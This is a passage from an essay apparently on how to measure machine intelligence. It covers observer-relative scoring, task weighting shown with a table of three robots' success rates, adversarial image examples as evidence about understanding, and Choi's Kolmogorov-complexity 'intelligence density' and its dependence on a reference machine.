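Sritriratanarak and Garcia give the example of a chess program that discovers a connection between chess and some branch of mathematics. If the measurer doesn't see the connection, the measurement will be biased. Their formula shows that the measurer will underrate this program and overrate one that also misses the connection. If the connection is real and counts as one unit of distance, and the program's model is otherwise perfect, the program should get a closeness of 1. A measurer who doesn't know about the connection treats it as a mistake and reports 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A second program that lacks only the connection should get 0.5, but the same measurer gives it 1.

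Sritriratanarak and Garcia think an objective, absolute test of intelligence is likely impossible, but that tests relative to the observer's intelligence are likely possible. In their definition, though, only the measurement is relative to the observer. The distance they want to measure comes from the real world, and the measurer in the example is wrong about it. The measurer could discover the error by checking whether the connection leads to better chess or to a valid proof.

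### Relative without being subjective

Calling intelligence a relation does not imply that it is a matter of opinion. Velocity is also a relation. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and an instrument could record either one.

A score relative to a published set of tasks can be objective in the same way. One robot in *On the Measure of a Model* averages 70% if handball, badminton and polo count equally, and 54% if polo counts for more. Anyone with the match results can calculate both figures. Barack and Jaegle similarly say there could be objective reasons for setting the threshold for success at a particular level.

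When a score depends on how impressed a judge feels, other people can't work it out from the system's results unless the judge states the rules behind it. Measurers can check whether their own judgement affects a score by publishing the tasks, the weights, the format and the rule for counting success, then asking people with different concepts to repeat the measurement. The scores depend only on the published choices if they agree, but the measurers' judgement is still affecting them if they differ by more than chance would explain.

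The published choices also depend on someone's judgement, so agreement among measurers doesn't prove that the tasks are good. They could all apply a test faithfully even though its English questions put some systems at a disadvantage. But critics can see that the questions are in English and propose others, which they couldn't do if the preference existed only in a judge's mind.

Velocity is also easier to work with than intelligence. If we know the train's speed, we can convert a passenger's speed relative to the train into their speed relative to the ground, but we can't work out how well a robot would swim from its average in three other sports. And if one passenger walks 2 km/h faster than another, the difference is the same relative to the train and to the ground, whereas the difference between two intelligence scores can reverse when the tasks change.

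### Abilities that don't fit on one scale

These reversals are central to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. They imagine a researcher who divides the mind's work into kinds of task, gives each kind a weight and calculates that a system's general intelligence is 3.56. There would always be another model, about as plausible, that gave a very different result. For example, there is no natural way to weigh knowing a lot against reasoning well about something new. It also isn't clear that recognising objects in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles belong to one ability.

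Their argument rules out a uniquely correct number, but some comparisons may not need one. Take three robots with these success rates:

| Robot | Handball | Badminton | Polo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 20% |

If polo has a weight of w and the other two sports share the rest, the averages in percent are

A = 90 − 60w, B = 60, C = 50 − 30w

A is ahead of B if polo counts for less than half, and behind if it counts for more. But C comes last whatever the weights, because both other robots beat it in every sport. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one comparison that is almost as secure, that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. This claim about generality doesn't depend on one person's choice of scale.

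Longer lists of tasks make such clear cases rarer. If C is the best swimmer, someone who cares mainly about swimming can rank it first. Two systems as different as a person and a language model will probably each be better at some tasks, so their ranking will depend on how the tasks are weighted. The weights matter less as AI improves. If a system matched or exceeded people at every task on a list, no weighting of those tasks could put people ahead.

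Measurers can also disagree about what counts as an error. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it an absurd label. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs don't understand what they classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people can't see. The mistake therefore doesn't show that the program was responding at random, just as an optical illusion doesn't show that people can't see. The label is still wrong if the task is to agree with people.

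Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance rather than as a hidden trait. They explain that an average isn't enough, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore add Hernández-Orallo's measure of spread, which needs a difficulty scale. Their approach avoids claims about what intelligence is, but the measurer still has to supply both the distribution of tasks and the difficulty scale.

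### A measure meant to work without an observer

Choi tries to remove the observer altogether. His intelligence density measures independent outputs per bit of description. Two outputs o and o′ are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the description of the other:

K(o | o′) ≈ K(o)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, so Choi regards independence as a fact about complexity and not about observers.

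Choi acknowledges that people judge independence differently. To most people, "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" are nearly the same output, while a poet may count them as two. He argues that both judgments approximate that of an ideal interrogator who would know K exactly, so one is closer to the truth.

But K itself depends on a reference machine. Suppose the word "adorable" takes 30 bits to describe on each of two machines. Given the word "lovely", it still takes 28 bits on the first machine, but only 5 on the second, which has a short instruction for replacing a word with a synonym. Two ideal interrogators who used different machines would then count different numbers of outputs, and neither would have made a mistake. Choi also says that the length of the system's description depends on the level of description. Storing each of a neural network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles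 its density.

His yes-or-no criterion for whether a system "knows" a domain is much more robust to the choice of reference machine, because it depends only on what happens as the domain grows without limit. Changing the machine changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which stops mattering as the outputs get longer. The carrying procedure therefore meets the criterion whichever universal machine is used. The choice matters again when a measurer wants a number for a finite system, or has to decide how large a test must be to stand in for the limit.

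Density wouldn't measure generality in any case. By Choi's figures, a single logic gate has a density of 0.25. The standard method of multiplication has a density of about 6.6n/800 for n-digit numbers, which is 0.08 at ten digits and exceeds the gate's density only from 31 digits. Brains and language models have low densities in any one domain because their descriptions are so long. Choi accepts this as a consequence of breadth. A measurer could instead count the domains that a system knows, but would first have to decide where one domain ends and the next begins.

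Choi's measure needs no observer partly because it ignores whether the outputs are correct. A program that adds two numbers and then adds 1 produces as many independent outputs as an ordinary adding program, from a description only slightly longer. The two have almost the same density, although one of them gets every sum wrong. To score the ordinary program higher, the measurer has to specify that the task is addition. Anyone can then check the answers, whatever they think of either program.
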